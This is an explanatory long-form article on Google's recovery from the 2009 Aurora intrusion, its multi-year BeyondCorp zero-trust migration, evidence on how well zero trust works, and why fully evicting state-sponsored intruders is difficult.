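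These accounts therefore leave out most of the important details of the eviction. They do not cover how many passwords and keys Google reset, whether it reset them all at once, how many computers it reinstalled or replaced, or what it changed in the sign-on system whose code the intruders had reached. Perlroth's excerpt describes the investigation but not the cleanup. Google probably reset a great many passwords, but this is a guess based on other companies, where intruders had copied whole password databases.

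Google went public on January 12, about four weeks after the alarm. It later advised keeping a response secret from an intruder who is still inside, so the team had probably carried out the main eviction before the announcement.

### What Google advises other companies to do

Heather Adkins, who ran Google's information security team during Aurora, co-wrote the recovery chapter. The chapter is probably the best public guide to what Google's responders learned, but it gives advice for imagined cases and doesn't record what they did in 2010.

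Its main rule is to understand an attack fully before trying to remove the attacker. Perry and colleagues give the example of a team that has found six compromised systems but doesn't know how the intruder got in. If the team takes those six offline to rebuild them, an intruder who also controls a seventh will notice and may destroy whatever is still within reach. The book's chapter on crisis management (Google) lists similar common mistakes, such as changing passwords or locking accounts before the investigation is finished, or logging in to a compromised server as an administrator, which gives the intruder a more powerful password. According to both chapters, it may be better to act on incomplete information if the intruder is already stealing sensitive data or destroying systems.

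The responders need somewhere to work that the intruder can't see. In one worked example, a company hurriedly builds them a small new environment. It uses its credit card to open an account with an outside cloud provider, and the responders connect only from freshly rebuilt laptops that the company's own management systems don't control.

For the rest of the company, the advice depends on how much the intruder controlled:

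- **Computers.** Reinstalling a machine from a known good copy is usually better than deleting the malware, because the team may not have found all of it. Against a skilled attacker, the company may even have to replace the hardware.
- **Management systems.** A server that configures laptops has to be clean before anyone uses it to rebuild them. The team can set up a new one on an isolated network and configure it by hand.
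- **Source code.** If an intruder has altered code on a build system, which turns source code into working programs, the team must find every program built during the risky period and everywhere the company installed it.
- **Passwords and keys.** Administrators' accounts come first, followed by accounts known to be compromised and those that open sensitive resources. If the team doesn't know which accounts the intruder holds, it may have to reset everybody's.

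If a team cannot work out when an intruder altered its systems, it cannot tell which backups are safe. Perry and colleagues write that it may then have to rebuild large parts of its infrastructure "in parallel from scratch". Google was close to this position in December 2009. Its alarms were new and could not show when the intruders had first arrived, and the intruders had had the chance to change code. Yet none of the accounts above describes Google rebuilding its corporate network in this way. Google's published advice is closer to building a new environment than anything it has described doing itself after Aurora.

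Adkins has given a possible reason. She told a 2018 workshop that common recovery methods are weaker than they seem, according to the National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018). Rebuilding one system may only push an attacker into another part of the network, and she had seen someone unwittingly reconnect a quarantined network to the live one. She knew of a small organization that had replaced everything, but considered this too expensive and impractical in most cases. She suggested reducing how much a company needs to trust in the first place, so that it would not need perfect recovery. She asked whether it would even matter if an intruder compromised a zero-trust network.

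This argument works well for the network itself, because an intruder who controls a switch gains little if no application trusts the network. It is weaker for a foothold in an engineer's laptop or in the source code, because BeyondCorp still has to trust both to some degree. Zero trust reduces the harm an intruder can do after an incomplete eviction, but it does not remove the intruder.

### What iSEC told other companies

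In February 2010, iSEC Partners gave other companies more immediate advice. Stamos wrote it for organizations that had found no sign of Aurora but could not rule it out, and he invited known victims to get in touch for a more aggressive plan.

Most of Stamos's first steps would help a company see what was happening on its network. The intruders' malware found its control servers by looking up domain names whose addresses changed often, and he had found that recording these lookups was the most effective way to track the attacks. He also recommended sensors inside the network, a central store for logs, and web proxies that could inspect even encrypted traffic. He wanted companies to check their VPN servers for unexpected users and take administrator rights away from almost all employees. They could test their antivirus software by deliberately infecting one of their own machines.

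His longer-term recommendations addressed the weaknesses the intruders had used. Administrators of the whole Windows network should log in only with smartcards, so that there would be no password to steal. Companies should stop using one shared administrator password on many computers, and should limit overseas offices to the internal systems they needed. He came closest to recommending a new environment when he suggested considering a separate Active Directory system for remote offices, but he would still have linked it to the old one so that staff could log in across both.

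Stamos kept companies' existing VPNs, Windows accounts and internal networks, and tried to make them harder to abuse and easier to monitor. A company could begin much of this within days, while BeyondCorp took Google years. At least one other company combined the two approaches. Dark Reading's *9 Years After* describes a firm that first responded to Aurora by fixing how it administered its Windows network. Over the following years it moved from passwords to certificates and then to login approvals sent to users' devices, and after nine years it was still making changes.

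### Why Google went further

Google has given slightly different dates for the start of BeyondCorp. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) dates the project to 2010, while Google wrote in 2019 that the old model's problems had become clear by 2011. Both are plausible, since a project this large could easily spend a year in planning.

Accounts of BeyondCorp's origin differ more on the reasons than on the dates. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that BeyondCorp was the direct result of Aurora, and that the attack showed Google it had been wrong to rely on the perimeter. He also linked Aurora to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-day flaws in its own and other companies' software, and to Google's practice of warning users whom governments have targeted.

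The 2019 account does not mention Aurora and gives mostly practical reasons for the shift to zero trust. Employees were working from homes, hotels and buses, and VPNs were awkward to use, especially on phones. Contractors worked in Google's offices but needed only a few of its systems. Some company applications now ran on other firms' clouds. Staff also regularly brought vulnerable or infected laptops inside the perimeter.

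The attack probably made the project urgent, and the practical benefits helped to keep it going. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer et al., 2017) roughly estimated that the time employees saved through easier remote access comfortably outweighed the cost of the system. That is Google's estimate of its own project, but it suggests how a security measure could keep its funding for years after the attack that prompted it.

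### A second network on the same switches

Before the migration, employees' computers were on a network that Google called Managed Privileged Client (MPC), from which they could connect directly to the company's servers. Google planned to move the computers to the Managed Non-Privileged network (MNP), where they could reach servers only through gateways that checked each connection.

Peck and colleagues considered the simpler plan of keeping the old network and blocking direct access to one application or server at a time. They decided that this would be hard to coordinate and that each new block might stop people from working. Google instead gave MNP its final, strict rules from the beginning and gradually moved computers onto it. MPC kept its old privileges for everyone still on it.

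MNP was a new network, but Google did not need to rewire its offices to create it. It was a virtual local area network (VLAN), which engineers define in software, and several VLANs can share the same switches and cables. Google reconfigured its switches to carry the new VLAN alongside the old one, so a laptop could switch between the two at the same desk.

Google then needed a way to put each computer on the right network. Its security team designed a new certificate authority, and other teams wrote tools to install a certificate on every company device. Google also adopted 802.1X, a standard that requires a device to identify itself before a switch connects it, so that a central policy server could assign each device to a VLAN.

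Google first programmed the policy server to copy the existing network assignments, including their complicated exceptions. For a while, Google only compared the server's assignments with the old ones, and it began using them when few differences remained. Nobody's access was supposed to change at this stage, so if something broke, the new equipment was probably the cause. Google took years to deploy 802.1X fully, and several more years passed before the policy server could use trust tiers from the device inventory.

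### Finding out who could move

Any program that expected to connect directly to a server would fail on MNP, so Google had to find these programs before their users did. It recorded a sample of the traffic passing through its corporate routers and looked for connections that would break. According to Saltonstall, the search also turned up unauthorized traffic, as well as services that Google had thought were long out of use.

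One of the predictable problems was that many employees kept their files on shared servers, using protocols that lacked strong encryption and authentication. Google moved their personal folders onto their own computers, with automatic backup to secure cloud storage, and replaced most other shared folders with Google Drive or similar services.

To find less obvious problems, Google wrote a simulator that ran on employees' computers:

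1. The simulator took MNP's real access rules and turned them into firewall rules for the individual computer.
2. The computer stayed on MPC and worked as usual. Whenever it made a connection that MNP would have blocked, the simulator recorded it.
3. The simulator sent these records to a central store. The source address showed which user would have had a problem, and the destination showed which service needed fixing.
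4. If a computer's traffic complied with the new rules over time, Google's software moved it to MNP automatically. If it did not, engineers worked on the services that were holding it back.

The simulator could also actually block the forbidden connections. Employees could try the new rules this way and turn them off if something failed, which was much faster than requesting a network change. Peck and colleagues credit this feature with giving them the confidence to move so many devices so quickly.

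Google made its fastest progress after it put its web applications behind the access proxy. The automatic process then moved more than half of all devices to MNP within a year. The migration as a whole was slower, because that year came after the long work on certificates and switches, and the first devices to move were those whose users relied on programs that already worked.

The method also had a flaw: new computers started out on MPC because Google had no traffic records for them. People who had not moved yet could also adopt new programs that depended on MPC, which created more work for the migration team. After fixing the most widely used problem applications, Google reversed the default and assigned every device to MNP, site by site, without waiting for evidence that each person could work there. It made exceptions for people whose jobs required programs that did not yet work on MNP,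 and dealt with complaints as they came in.

Google began the rollout with a small pilot near the project team, continued at offices with local experts, and moved the riskier kinds of work later. It emailed employees a timeline before they moved, and those with urgent deadlines could postpone the date on a website. The share of support requests caused by BeyondCorp fell from 0.8% to 0.3% by 2017. Peck and colleagues say the migration caused 30% fewer problems than similar internal changes. These numbers show that the migration disrupted little work, but they do not measure whether it made Google safer.

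Google reduced its use of the VPN in a similar way. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google stopped giving new employees VPN access by default. If someone went 45 days without using the VPN for anything that BeyondCorp could not provide, Google warned them and removed their access 30 days later. In 2017 the company still hoped to shut the VPN down entirely.

### Applications that did not use the web

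The access proxy was built for web traffic, which a lot of office software does not use. Some design programs look for their files on a network drive. Others open their own connections to a server, or must contact a license server before they start. Even some web-based tools could not present a certificate.

Google found a workaround for each kind of program. For simple tools that used web traffic but could not identify themselves, it installed a small helper program on employees' computers that supplied the certificate. Programs that needed only one connection could often send it through SSH. For those that used many connections or could not tolerate delay, Google built an encrypted tunnel that reached only the servers the program needed.

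Some of the temporary fixes brought back a little of the network-based trust that Google was trying to remove. For certain difficult applications, the access proxy accepted requests from MNP without a certificate, because the device had already shown one to join the network. Google also opened direct routes from MNP to some essential services, but only if the responsible team had a concrete plan for replacing them.

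Many exceptions outlasted these plans. Gonçalves and colleagues describe the users who stayed on MPC, some of whom worked in important areas such as financial operations and physical security. Google had too many employees to approve each exception by hand, so full-time staff could grant themselves one by choosing from a list of known incompatible tasks. Temporary workers and vendors had to ask through their managers. Three more exceptions, which Google called "MNP holes", applied to the whole network. They allowed direct connections to printers, direct SSH connections for work that moved a lot of data, and access to the chat servers that engineers used in emergencies.

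After the main rollout succeeded, managers lost interest. Work on the remaining cases lacked funding, and Google switched off the traffic analysis that had shown which programs people were using. The number of people with exceptions grew, in groups of dozens to thousands, and the BeyondCorp team understood less and less about what they needed. Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that exceptions should at least expire unless someone renews them, and that waiting for teams to update their own systems does not work.

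The pandemic helped break the deadlock. MPC existed only inside Google's offices, so when the offices closed, people who depended on it needed another way to work. Many of them moved to the VPN during 2020 and 2021, and Google could then withdraw their MPC access as long as they kept using the VPN after returning to the office. The project was meant to eliminate the VPN, which still granted access partly based on the network, but it was now sending people back to it. However, each permitted kind of traffic now had a known owner, and employees could no longer come to depend on MPC without anyone noticing. Google also built a narrower VPN that connects each user only to a fixed set of servers.

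To deal with the remaining groups, Google assembled a team of security engineers, support staff and project managers. The team gave departments deadlines months in advance. Employees could opt out temporarily if they described the work that required it, and these descriptions helped the team find programs it had not known about. Google also closed the three holes by moving printing to an outside cloud service, sending SSH through its own proxy, and moving the emergency chat servers to its production infrastructure, the systems that run its public services.

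By June 2023 Google had moved its employees off the privileged network, although a few specialized uses of the VPN remained. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls the effort a "near decade-long push", which fits a start in 2014, when Google published its first BeyondCorp paper. Saltonstall dates the start to 2010, which would mean the move took about thirteen years.

### What Google replaced, converted and kept

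| Part of the environment | What Google did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employee network | Set up MNP beside MPC, then moved everyone off MPC | Replaced |
| Basis for access | Stopped relying on the network, apart from some VPN uses | Replaced |
| Device certificates | Created a new certificate authority and equipped every device | Replaced |
| Shared file servers | Moved most files to local disks and cloud services | Mostly replaced |
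| Network switches | Reconfigured them to carry both networks | Converted |
| Employees' computers | Reassigned them from MPC to MNP | Converted |
| Internal web applications | Put them behind the access proxy | Converted |
| Staff | Taught them the new system | Kept |
| Source code | Went on developing it | Kept |
| Production systems | Kept them running and built parts of BeyondCorp on them | Kept |

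People sometimes say that Google started afresh after Aurora, and Walker's speech could leave that impression because he went straight from the failure of the old security model to the launch of the new one. This is a fair description of the design. Google abandoned the idea that the internal network deserved trust, whereas most companies at the time would have tried to guard the network better.

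Google's new network inherited a good deal of trust from the old one, so it was not a fresh environment, which would have inherited none. The migration software moved a laptop to MNP when its traffic complied with the new rules. This tested whether the laptop would keep working, but could not show whether an intruder had tampered with it. Google assessed devices separately for their trust tiers, but much of the information it used came from the devices themselves. The company had probably retired most of its 2009 computers before the migration ended, because laptops wear out. That would have removed some old footholds, though only by accident and over several years.

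The two networks also led to the same servers. MNP users had to reach them through a gateway, but a computer on MPC could still connect directly. As long as MPC existed, an intruder on it could try to attack those servers, so moving half the company to MNP did not make half the company's data safe.

Google's engineers kept working with source code that the intruders had been able to reach, and the papers on the migration do not describe any effort to check it. Google may well have checked it during the emergency, and investigators found no evidence that the intruders had altered code at any of the companies. But BeyondCorp would not find a change made in 2009, because it controls access to the repository and does not check the code inside.

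Google had more reason to keep its production systems. Girouard wrote that the intruders had compromised intellectual property on the corporate network, but that Google believed its customers' data in the cloud remained secure. If so, Google had a large set of clean systems to build on. It extended some of them into the access proxy, and later moved the emergency chat servers into production behind that proxy, so that only trusted machines could reach them. A company that could not tell which of its systems were clean would not have had such a base.

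### What made the conversion possible

Google's executives supported BeyondCorp from very early on, and the project team regularly confirmed that they still did. The team needed this support because it had to ask nearly every department to change how it worked. The migration stalled when managers' interest faded during the long tail, and the later team had to seek help from a network of directors and vice presidents across the company to finish the job.

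Google could also build what it needed. Its engineers wrote the simulator, the access proxy and the tunnels. A director and a technical program manager led a global team of specialists in networks, security, computers and support. Few companies could have done this in 2010, but a company today can buy many of the same components, some from Google.

Google's control of its own software may have mattered even more. Google preferred applications that run in a web browser, which Peck and colleagues admit was unusual. Most of its heavily used tools could go behind the access proxy with modest changes. Google also makes the Chrome browser, and installed an extension in it that automatically directed employees' requests to the proxy. Most of the programs that took longest to move were written by other companies. A business that relies mainly on purchased desktop software would probably have taken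 much longer to move its last programs.

Finally, Google had time to migrate gradually. Each stage brought some benefit, such as easier remote access. The company could also leave thousands of people on the old network for years because, as far as anyone has reported, it had already removed the intruders. A company that started the same migration with an intruder still inside would have shared its old network with that intruder for most of the process.

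## How well has zero trust worked?

BeyondCorp would have stopped the Aurora intruders from logging in with cracked passwords from their own computers, which was their easiest way of moving around. It would have done much less to stop an intruder who controlled an engineer's laptop. The public record since then broadly fits this. Google reported in 2018 that phishing had stopped working against its staff, but a few years later one of its engineers copied AI trade secrets for almost a year on a company laptop. Whether zero trust reduces the number of breaches overall is still largely a matter of judgment, because good measurements don't exist.

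### Aurora against BeyondCorp

Google has never fully described the middle stages of the attack on it, so any replay of the attack has to take those stages from the companies Stamos investigated. The table assumes the finished system, with hardware keys for every employee and no privileged network, which Google did not complete until 2023.

| What the intruders did in 2009 | Effect of BeyondCorp | Why |
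|---|---|---|
| Studied employees on social networks | None | This happens outside the company |
| Infected a laptop through a browser flaw | Slows it at best | Google can bar old browsers, but not fix a flaw it doesn't know about |
| Controlled the laptop over an outgoing connection | None | Employees' laptops need the internet |
| Logged in with cracked passwords | Blocks it | The intruders' computers are not in the inventory |
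| Moved to developers' computers | Slows it | The employee network offers no direct route, but a new malicious link might work |
| Opened the code from a developer's laptop | Leaves it open | The user and the device both pass |
| Copied the code to outside servers | Mostly leaves it open | Logs may reveal it, perhaps much later |

BeyondCorp might have prevented the first infection by luck. At the time, Microsoft knew of successful attacks only on Internet Explorer 6. A rule requiring a current browser would have moved employees from that version to version 8, whose default settings blocked the exploit. But the intruders had prepared for months and would probably have tried another flaw.

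Zero trust helps most clearly against stolen passwords, which the intruders at Stamos's clients used to get by without malware. Under BeyondCorp, they would also have needed a working company laptop and, later, the employee's hardware key. They would have needed malware throughout, which would have given defenders something to find.

Lateral movement would have been slower. The intruders could not have connected directly from a laptop in Beijing to a developer's computer in California, so they would have had to infect that computer separately. That may not have been very hard, because they would have controlled an employee's chat account, and people tend to click on links from colleagues. Each attempt would still have risked exposing the browser flaw and setting off an alarm.

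The employee network also had a gap here for years. Gonçalves and colleagues explain that its exception for direct SSH connections applied no matter who was connecting. An intruder on an ordinary laptop could have tried to reach other machines over SSH, but would have needed a valid login to get in.

### The hijacked laptop

Suppose the intruders do infect the laptop of a developer who works on the login code. The laptop has every patch, its disk is encrypted, and the malware hides well enough that nothing unusual shows up in the device's reports. The developer signs in and touches her hardware key. The malware waits until she has finished, then sends its own requests through her browser. It can't copy the laptop's private key out of the chip that stores it, but it can get the laptop to use the key, just as the browser does. The access proxy receives a request from an authorized user on a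 listed device in the highest trust tier, and approves it.

BeyondCorp limits this intruder to the hours when the laptop is running and to what the developer can open, though in 2009 developers could open a great deal. Each of his requests also leaves a record under her name, but that might not have helped quickly. The intruders reportedly took two days to steal the login system's code, and one who spread the same copying over a month could look a lot like a busy programmer.

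BeyondCorp may make one kind of detection harder. Stamos's best way of tracking Aurora was to record the domain names that computers looked up on the company network. A laptop in a café makes those lookups on somebody else's network, so the company has to record them with software on the laptop, where malware may be able to interfere.

Something close to the hijacked-laptop case happened at Microsoft in 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft believed that Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without discovering the compromise and let the device onto its network. The intruders then captured a login token and replayed it to pose as the engineer. At Google, a token replayed from another computer would have arrived without the laptop's certificate, and the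 access proxy should have rejected the request. But if Google had enrolled the compromised laptop as its own, the intruders could have sent their requests from the laptop itself.

### Security keys and login tokens

Google's best published result concerns phishing. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that nobody had successfully phished any of Google's more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when the company began requiring physical security keys (a basic one cost $20). Before that, employees had typed in one-time codes from a phone app, which a fake login page can collect and pass on to the real site within seconds. A security key signs a message tied to the address of the site the browser is visiting, so a signature made for the fake page doesn't work on the real one.

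Google's spokesperson made a slightly narrower claim, that the company had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". This excludes any that nobody noticed, and Google gave no figure for the years before 2017. Even so, about eighteen months without a known case among 85,000 people is hard to attribute to luck, especially since there is a clear technical reason to expect it. The security keys deserve more of the credit than BeyondCorp, since a company could hand out keys and keep its perimeter. The keys also wouldn't have stopped the first step of Aurora, because the malicious link installed malware rather than asking for a password.

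The Board's 2024 review, drawing on Google's own briefing, describes how Google changed its login system after Aurora. The main change was to login tokens. Services often accept any token with a valid digital signature, so an intruder who steals the signing key can create tokens for anyone. Google moved as far as possible to "stateful" tokens, which have a unique identifier that Google records in a database when it issues them. Google can then detect a forged token even if its signature is valid, because the token isn't in the database.

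Some tokens can't work this way, so Google made those expire sooner. It also began replacing its signing keys automatically wherever it could, so that a stolen key would soon stop working. It introduced zero-trust networks and hardware keys to protect the login systems themselves.

Microsoft had much weaker protection on the system that Storm-0558 exploited in 2023. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. A separate flaw let a consumer key open corporate mailboxes too. With that single key, the intruders reached accounts at 22 organizations and about 500 related personal accounts.

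The Board found that the other major cloud providers had learned from Aurora and had each secured their login systems differently. Amazon, for example, has customers sign each request so that the signature authorizes only that action, while Oracle gives every customer a separate pair of keys. The Board concluded that Microsoft had not done enough to rebuild its older systems.

This is fairly good evidence that Google drew the right lesson from the theft of its login code, but weaker evidence of how well the changes have worked. The Board investigated an intrusion at Microsoft in great detail, whereas Google only described the design of its defenses to the Board, which didn't test them. That design would probably have stopped this particular forgery. The Board didn't try to determine whether intruders have found another way into Google.

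### Two thefts from Google

In June 2025, intruders stole data from a database that Google kept with Salesforce, an outside company that sells customer-management software. Google disclosed the theft in August by updating *The Cost of a Call* (2025), a Google Threat Intelligence Group article from June about the same kind of attack. The group behind these attacks, which Google calls UNC6040, phones employees and persuades them to give it access to their company's Salesforce data. According to the news site Cyber Daily, the attackers then used an application to get into the database and copy its contents.

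The damage seems to have been small. SecurityWeek's *Google Discloses Data Breach via Salesforce Hack* reports that the intruders took contact information and notes about small and medium businesses before Google cut off their access. Google said most of this information was publicly available and that the intruders had not reached payment data.

A security key is little help if a caller can persuade an employee to log in properly and then approve a malicious application. The application can then reach Salesforce's servers without going through Google's access proxy. This is a gap in zero trust in NIST's broader sense, which includes the services a company rents. It would be unfair to count it as a failure of BeyondCorp, which Google built to protect its internal applications.

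The case of Linwei Ding is better evidence about BeyondCorp itself. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for the data centers where it trains large AI models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's defenses. Google identified and authenticated every device before it could use the corporate network, and required two-factor login. It also logged file transfers and gave access to the most sensitive documents only to employees whose jobs involved them. Ding met all the conditions for access. His job required the documents, and he opened them on his Google-issued MacBook.

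According to the indictment, Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023. The method helped him avoid immediate detection, even though Google had a system for catching suspicious data transfers.

Google caught Ding in December 2023, after he uploaded more files to a second account while he was in China. Google automatically limited what employees could access from there, but evidently not enough to prevent this. Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup. It searched his past activity only after learning this, and discovered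 the first 1,000 files. Its staff also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The stolen material covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the trade secret counts.

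On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, also lists two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

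Google did not design BeyondCorp to stop an employee from taking what his job allows him to read, and probably no access system could. But an intruder in control of Ding's laptop would have had the same permissions, so his case is also the best public evidence on the hijacked-laptop problem. That evidence is discouraging, because the theft went unnoticed for more than a year and a half even though the August ruling described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in the words of Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A state intelligence service would presumably be more careful. But Google did find the earlier uploads in its logs once it had a reason to look, whereas in 2009 most companies kept few records of who opened their source code.

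### Wider adoption, and what anyone has measured

The US government adopted zero trust without proof that it prevents breaches. In *Applying Zero Trust on Google Cloud*, a guide for Google's customers, Schmult, Raouda and colleagues call a federal order of May 2021 perhaps the most prominent push for it. The order called for bold changes on the grounds that "incremental improvements will not give us the security we need".

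The White House Office of Management and Budget followed in January 2022 with memorandum M-22-09, which gave civilian agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet a list of goals. They had to introduce phishing-resistant logins, keep a complete inventory of their devices and encrypt web traffic inside their networks. Each agency also had to open at least one internal system to the internet without requiring a VPN, much as Google had done. The Defense Department set a later deadline, the end of September 2027. Most of these goals involve installing something, so an agency can meet them all without anyone finding out whether fewer intruders get in.

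The 2023 theft of government email allows a rough comparison between the State Department and the Commerce Department. The forged tokens passed Microsoft's access checks at both. State had paid for a more expensive license that included logs of every mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity. They noticed the intrusion on June 15, two days after the first access they reported to the FBI. Commerce did not have those logs. The intruders first reached its data on June 6, and it found out only when Microsoft called on June 23.

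Two agencies are too few to generalize from, and the State Department still lost about 60,000 emails. But monitoring is as much a part of zero trust as access checks are, and in this case it worked after the checks had failed.

Surveys suggest that most adopters have not gone very far. Gartner, a research firm, reported in 2024 that 63% of organizations worldwide had fully or partly put a zero-trust strategy in place. For most of them, it covered half or less of their systems and reduced their overall risk by a quarter or less. The risk figure is an estimate by the people running the programs, who might overstate it. The limited progress is consistent with Google's experience, where the last few groups of users took years to move.

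Figures on breaches are scarcer and harder to interpret. In IBM's 2021 study of data breaches, the average breach cost $3.28 million at organizations with mature zero trust and $5.04 million at those without it. The study included only organizations that had suffered a breach, so it can't show whether zero trust makes one less likely. The lower cost may mean that zero trust limits the damage, or that careful companies are better at both adopting new security models and cleaning up after an attack.

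The same problem affects almost any comparison of this kind. Companies choose whether to adopt zero trust, and those that do probably have larger security teams and more executive support. Nobody has assigned it to companies at random. Even Google introduced BeyondCorp over the same years as security keys, the new token system and much better monitoring, so it would be hard to separate their effects.

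A company could compare its own record before and after adopting zero trust. Schmult and colleagues suggest counting breaches, but warn that this requires accurate data from before the change. Google's earlier data can't have been very good, because its alarms were new when it found the Aurora intruders. Better alarms can also make a company's record look worse, since it starts finding intrusions it would once have missed. Some failures also stay out of the count for a long time. For example, a tally of known thefts by Google employees in November 2023 would not have included Ding.

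The case for zero trust therefore rests mainly on our understanding of how attacks work. We have some confidence that a cracked password is less useful when the login also requires a company laptop and a hardware key, but we know far less about how many breaches this prevents in a year.

### Does zero trust only move the trust elsewhere?

Skeptics object that zero trust only moves trust from the network to the login system and the employee's device, which intruders can attack instead. Google's engineers accept part of this objection. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that systems that provide VPN-like connections over an ordinary network are often less transparent than an access proxy, and that a company may end up trusting this new network as it once trusted the old one.

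The people linked to Aurora do seem to have targeted the login systems that zero trust relies on. Google's analysts linked Aurora to both Storm-0558 and a 2011 attack on the security company RSA, in which intruders stole the secret keys behind SecurID, a device that generated login codes for tens of millions of people. So the same group may have been interested in login software in 2009, stolen login secrets in 2011 and forged login tokens in 2023. These attacks all get around checks on which network a request comes from.

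Defenders of zero trust can reply that a few important systems are easier to protect than a whole company network. A company can keep its signing keys in isolated hardware, replace them every month and record every time someone accesses them. It could never watch every cable and server in its offices that closely. Improving the login system also immediately benefits every application that relies on it.

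The Board's recommendations support this reply. They include stateful tokens, frequent automatic key replacement, separate keys for each customer, and tokens tied to a single session so that a thief can't reuse them elsewhere. At least one major provider already used each of these measures, and the Board judged that any of them would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion.

But the reply assumes that the company monitors these systems. Microsoft almost certainly knew that its signing keys were sensitive, yet it had no logs to show how or when this one was stolen. Concentrating trust also makes failures larger. The stolen key, combined with Microsoft's other flaw, could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox, whereas a cracked password opens one person's account.

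The trade still looks good for login systems, at least at companies with the staff to manage them well. It is less convincing for devices, because there are so many. Google can concentrate its defenses around a few signing keys, but it has several hundred thousand laptops and phones. Its engineers use theirs to read email, open links from strangers and run unfinished code, and many of those devices can also access something worth stealing.

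## Can a network be cleaned after a state intruder has been inside?

Zero trust limits what an intruder can do from a hijacked laptop, but the company still has to remove the intruder. Some companies that try to remove state intruders probably succeed, but they can rarely prove it, because a network with a well-hidden intruder can show as little suspicious activity as a clean one.

### Why eviction is hard

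The defenders have to find every foothold, because the intruder needs only one to stay in. Suppose an intruder has three footholds and the defenders have a 90% chance of finding each. If those chances are independent, they will find all three 73% of the time. With ten footholds, the figure drops to 35%. The real odds may be better, since one group's backdoors often look alike and finding one helps find the others. But a careful group can vary its backdoors or rely on footholds that aren't malware, such as a working password.

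The intruders behind a backdoor called BRICKSTORM seem to have planned for partial discovery. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe investigations by Google-owned Mandiant at American law firms, technology companies and other organizations. They suspect the intruders were groups linked to China. The intruders typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others in reserve. They preferred network appliances, which include firewalls and VPN servers, because these often can't run ordinary security software and companies often keep poor records of them. In several cases the intruders later deleted the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups.

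An intruder who copies a Windows network's Active Directory database, which stores its login credentials, also gets the secret key that the network uses to issue login tickets. He can then forge a ticket for any user, so changing everyone's password doesn't lock him out. The company also has to change that key twice, because Windows keeps accepting the previous key after the first change.

Intruders can also watch the investigation. At one BRICKSTORM victim, they installed a new copy of the backdoor on an internal server after the company had begun its response, with a timer that kept it from contacting its control server until a set date months later. If the company had removed everything it could see and then monitored its network traffic for a few weeks, it would have missed this copy. The same intruders often read the email of system administrators, who are likely to be discussing any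 cleanup.

For this reason, *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, a 2020 joint advisory by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gives much the same advice as Google's responders. Defenders should stay off the network they are investigating and avoid resetting passwords too early, since an intruder with many accounts will switch to another.

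### The clean-source rule

Microsoft's security guidance for administrators includes the clean source principle, under which anything that can change a system must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself.

The rule applies along a whole chain. If an administrator's laptop can change a server that holds source code, and a program that installs updates can change the laptop, then anyone who controls the update program controls the server, even if the server has perfect settings and nobody has attacked it directly.

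The BRICKSTORM intruders used such a chain. Many companies run dozens of virtual machines, which are simulated computers, on each physical computer, and manage them with a program called vCenter. Yoder and colleagues found that in at least two cases, the intruders used vCenter to clone the virtual machines that held the company's most sensitive passwords. They read the files directly from the copied disks without switching the clones on, so the security software inside never ran. According to one log, they deleted the copy less than half an hour after they started cloning.

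In a recovery, the rule mainly determines the order of work, which is why Google advises cleaning management servers before using them to rebuild laptops. The rebuild has to start from something the intruder could not have changed. Reinstalling a computer's operating system usually doesn't change its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. An intruder who has altered the firmware can keep access after the operating system is reinstalled, and sometimes even after the disk is replaced.

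### Thompson's compiler

A compromised compiler can change every program a company builds, even if people have read the source code and found no tampering. This is possible because computers run the machine code that the compiler produces from the source code.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how far this could go in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the Turing Award. He described an attack in three steps:

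1. He changed the compiler so that it recognized the source code of the Unix login program. When it compiled that program, it added a backdoor that accepted a secret password. Nobody would find this in the login program's source, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see it.
2. Compilers are programs too, and a new version of a compiler is usually compiled with the old one. Thompson added a second change, so that the compiler also recognized its own source code. When it compiled itself, it inserted both changes into the result.
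3. He compiled this altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler. Then he deleted both changes from the source.

After this, the source code was all clean, but any new login program still had a backdoor. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source did not help, because the altered compiler put both changes back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

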